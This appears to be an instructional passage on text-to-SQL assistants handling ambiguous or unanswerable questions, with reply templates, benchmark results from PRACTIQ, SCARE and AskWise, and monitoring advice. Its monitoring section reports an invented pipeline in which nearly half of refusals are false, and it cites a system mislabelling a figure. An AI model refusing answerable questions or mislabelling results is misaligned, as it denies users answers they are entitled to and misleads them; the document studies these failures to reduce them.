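If a system declines a question without giving a reason, the user has to guess why. CoSQL, an earlier collection of database conversations, contains replies such as "Sorry, I can't answer this question using SQL." According to *PRACTIQ*, such replies can discourage users from asking a follow-up question. A useful reply depends on why the system declined. The following examples use the concert database.

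| Reason | What to do | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated input | Explain what the system can do | "I can answer questions about these orchestras and their shows, such as attendance by year." |
| Missing column or link | Name the missing data and offer the nearest answerable question | "The database doesn't record hall capacity. Would average attendance help?" |
| Outside knowledge | Name the missing fact | "The database has no list of Grammy winners. I can list the conductors." |
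| Task beyond SQL | Offer the data for the task | "I can't forecast attendance, but I can show it for 2024 and 2025." |
| Contradictory conditions | Point out the conflict and suggest a repair | "Each show has only one year. Do you mean orchestras that played in both?" |
| Ambiguity | Ask which reading the user means, or answer both | "Smallest by total attendance or by average per show?" |
| False assumption | Correct it | "I don't know of any Lakeside Orchestra." |
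| Period not covered | State what the records cover | "The records start in 2024." |
| Low confidence in the query | Admit the doubt without blaming the data | "I couldn't answer this reliably. An analyst may be able to help." |

If an error check withheld the query, the data may well exist, so telling the user that it doesn't could be false. A pipeline can avoid this mistake by basing its reply on its record of which check declined the question.

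When data is missing, Sullutrone and colleagues expect the explanation to name the missing table, column or link and to suggest asking the database administrator. If the system offers a related figure instead, it should label the figure by what it measures. For example, 1326.4 labelled "average attendance" is a correct answer to a different question, but the same number labelled "average capacity" is the kind of mislabelled result that *M3* produced.

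The wrong type of reply can waste the user's time. In an analysis of errors on *SCARE*, models labelled unanswerable questions as ambiguous about as often as they tried to answer them. One question was about a patient's diagnosis "in other departments", but the database had no information on departments, so asking the user which department they meant would not help.

### PRACTIQ and its four-turn conversations

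*PRACTIQ* provides about 2,800 conversations for training and testing such replies, 1,802 of them about ambiguous or unanswerable questions. These usually have four turns: the user's question, the assistant's request for clarification, the user's reply, and the assistant's SQL with an explanation of the result. The researchers altered the databases behind Spider questions, generated the final SQL, and then had a language model write a user reply that led to it.

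The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the right final query when given the rest of the conversation.

| Category | Example of the problem | Correct SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous output column | "capacity", with columns for standing and seating | 67% |
| Ambiguous filter column | the same value appears in two suitable columns | 77% |
| Ambiguous value | "Chemistry", with organic and physical chemistry listed | 68% |
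| Ambiguous criterion | "underage", with no age limit given | 77% |
| Missing output column | an athlete's nickname | 65% |
| Missing filter column | a town known for tin mining | 65% |
| Missing value | the New York Yankees, who are not in the table | 74% |
| Missing link | students' library loans, with no link between the tables | 77% |
| Answerable | an original Spider question | 79% |

The model averaged 72% over all the questions. In a separate test, with three examples per category, it chose the right one of these nine categories 74% of the time, compared with 88% for SQL experts on a sample. Supplying the exact relevant database values raised the model's accuracy to 77%. If a conversation succeeded only when both steps went right, and mistakes in one were unrelated to mistakes in the other, about 54% would succeed.

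That is only a rough estimate, because a system with the wrong category can still ask a useful question. But it shows why scores on a prepared conversation can be too optimistic. Sullutrone and colleagues criticize *PRACTIQ* for supplying the clarification instead of requiring the system to ask for it. In their tests, simulated users replied to whatever the system asked. Even with the correct category and a useful reply, models often wrote the wrong SQL for ambiguous questions. Stronger models usually stopped asking once they had a relevant answer, while weaker ones kept asking.

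### Decline, ask or answer with the assumption stated

If the information needed to answer a question is missing, the system should decline. If the question is ambiguous, the system can ask which reading the user means, answer one reading and state the assumption, or answer several readings at once. Commercial products differ, according to Xu and colleagues. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if its configured instructions tell it to, and the response of Microsoft's Fabric data agent also depends on such instructions.

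Xu and colleagues compared these approaches using a simulated user who had one reading in mind. When one in five questions was ambiguous, their method of answering each reading in a separate call needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking first, and got 9 more final answers right. Compared with giving a single answer and stating the assumption, it needed 15 fewer turns per 100 requests and got 13 more final answers right. It used 1.1 to 1.5 extra model calls per request.

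The simulated user always recognized the intended reading, though. A real user might copy the first number and ignore the alternative. Showing several answers therefore works best when there are only two or three readings and the system can label them clearly. If a mistake would be serious, asking first is safer because users can't act on a number they haven't seen.

A system doesn't need to ask which reading the user meant if every reading gives the same answer. "Which orchestra draws the largest audience?" has the same two readings as the question about the smallest, but the Riverside Philharmonic leads by both total and average attendance. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) tests for this by running the candidate queries before asking anything. It also tries out possible corrections to doubtful records, and asks about a choice only if that choice alone can change the answer. On 120 sales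 tasks, asking about everything took four questions per task, and 79% of them were irrelevant. *AskWise* averaged 0.84 questions and still always reached the right answer. This result assumes that users are truthful and that the list of possible readings and corrections is complete.

Two readings of a question can give the same result now but different results after the data change. Liang and colleagues found that in 424 of 1,206 pairs of competing queries, the results matched at first but differed after they swapped two values in one column. A saved monthly report should therefore show which reading it uses, even if the readings give the same result today.

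When the system has to ask a question, it should ask about something the user knows. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) allows one clarifying question per turn. It forbids asking about anything the schema settles or asking the user to confirm table names, column names or stored values. *AmbiSQL* uses multiple-choice questions that the user can skip or answer with "Others". A system can combine the two approaches if the choices use everyday words, such as "seating or standing capacity?", instead of column identifiers.

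After the user replies, the system should keep the original request and add the user's choice to it as one clause. Many products instead rewrite the whole request, which can drop a formula or an output column. Xu and colleagues got correct SQL in 80.7% of cases by adding a clause, 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points more than by two methods of rewriting.

### What to monitor in use

Test results describe a system before launch, but users, data and models change afterwards. A team should monitor false refusals separately from wrong answers, because users notice false refusals but usually don't notice when an answer is wrong.

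In the invented pipeline above, the system declines 252 of 1,000 questions, and 121 of these refusals are false. The team could easily miss such a high share, because the gate stops the parser from writing a query that someone could check. To find false refusals, the team can run the parser in the background on a random sample of declined questions and have an analyst judge the results. By counting them separately for each check, the team can see which threshold to change.

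Someone who knows both SQL and the business should also review a random sample of delivered answers, since complaints are a poor substitute. In the invented pipeline, 4.3% of delivered answers are wrong. With a sample of 400, the team could estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, while a sample of 50 might contain only one or two errors. The team can also review additional answers chosen for their low confidence scores, but it should leave them out of the estimate.

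The team should rerun the paired test questions after every schema change. If someone adds a capacity column to the concert database, a gate trained on the old schema may keep rejecting questions about capacity. If someone removes the conductor column, old example queries may cause the parser to write queries that still use it. A column can also become unreliable without a schema change, such as when staff stop filling it in, so the team should track the share of empty cells and the dates each table covers.

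A new model requires the same tests, and Song and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour may also drift from the data used to train its monitor. The database's owner can also use the log of refusals to see which missing data users request most often.
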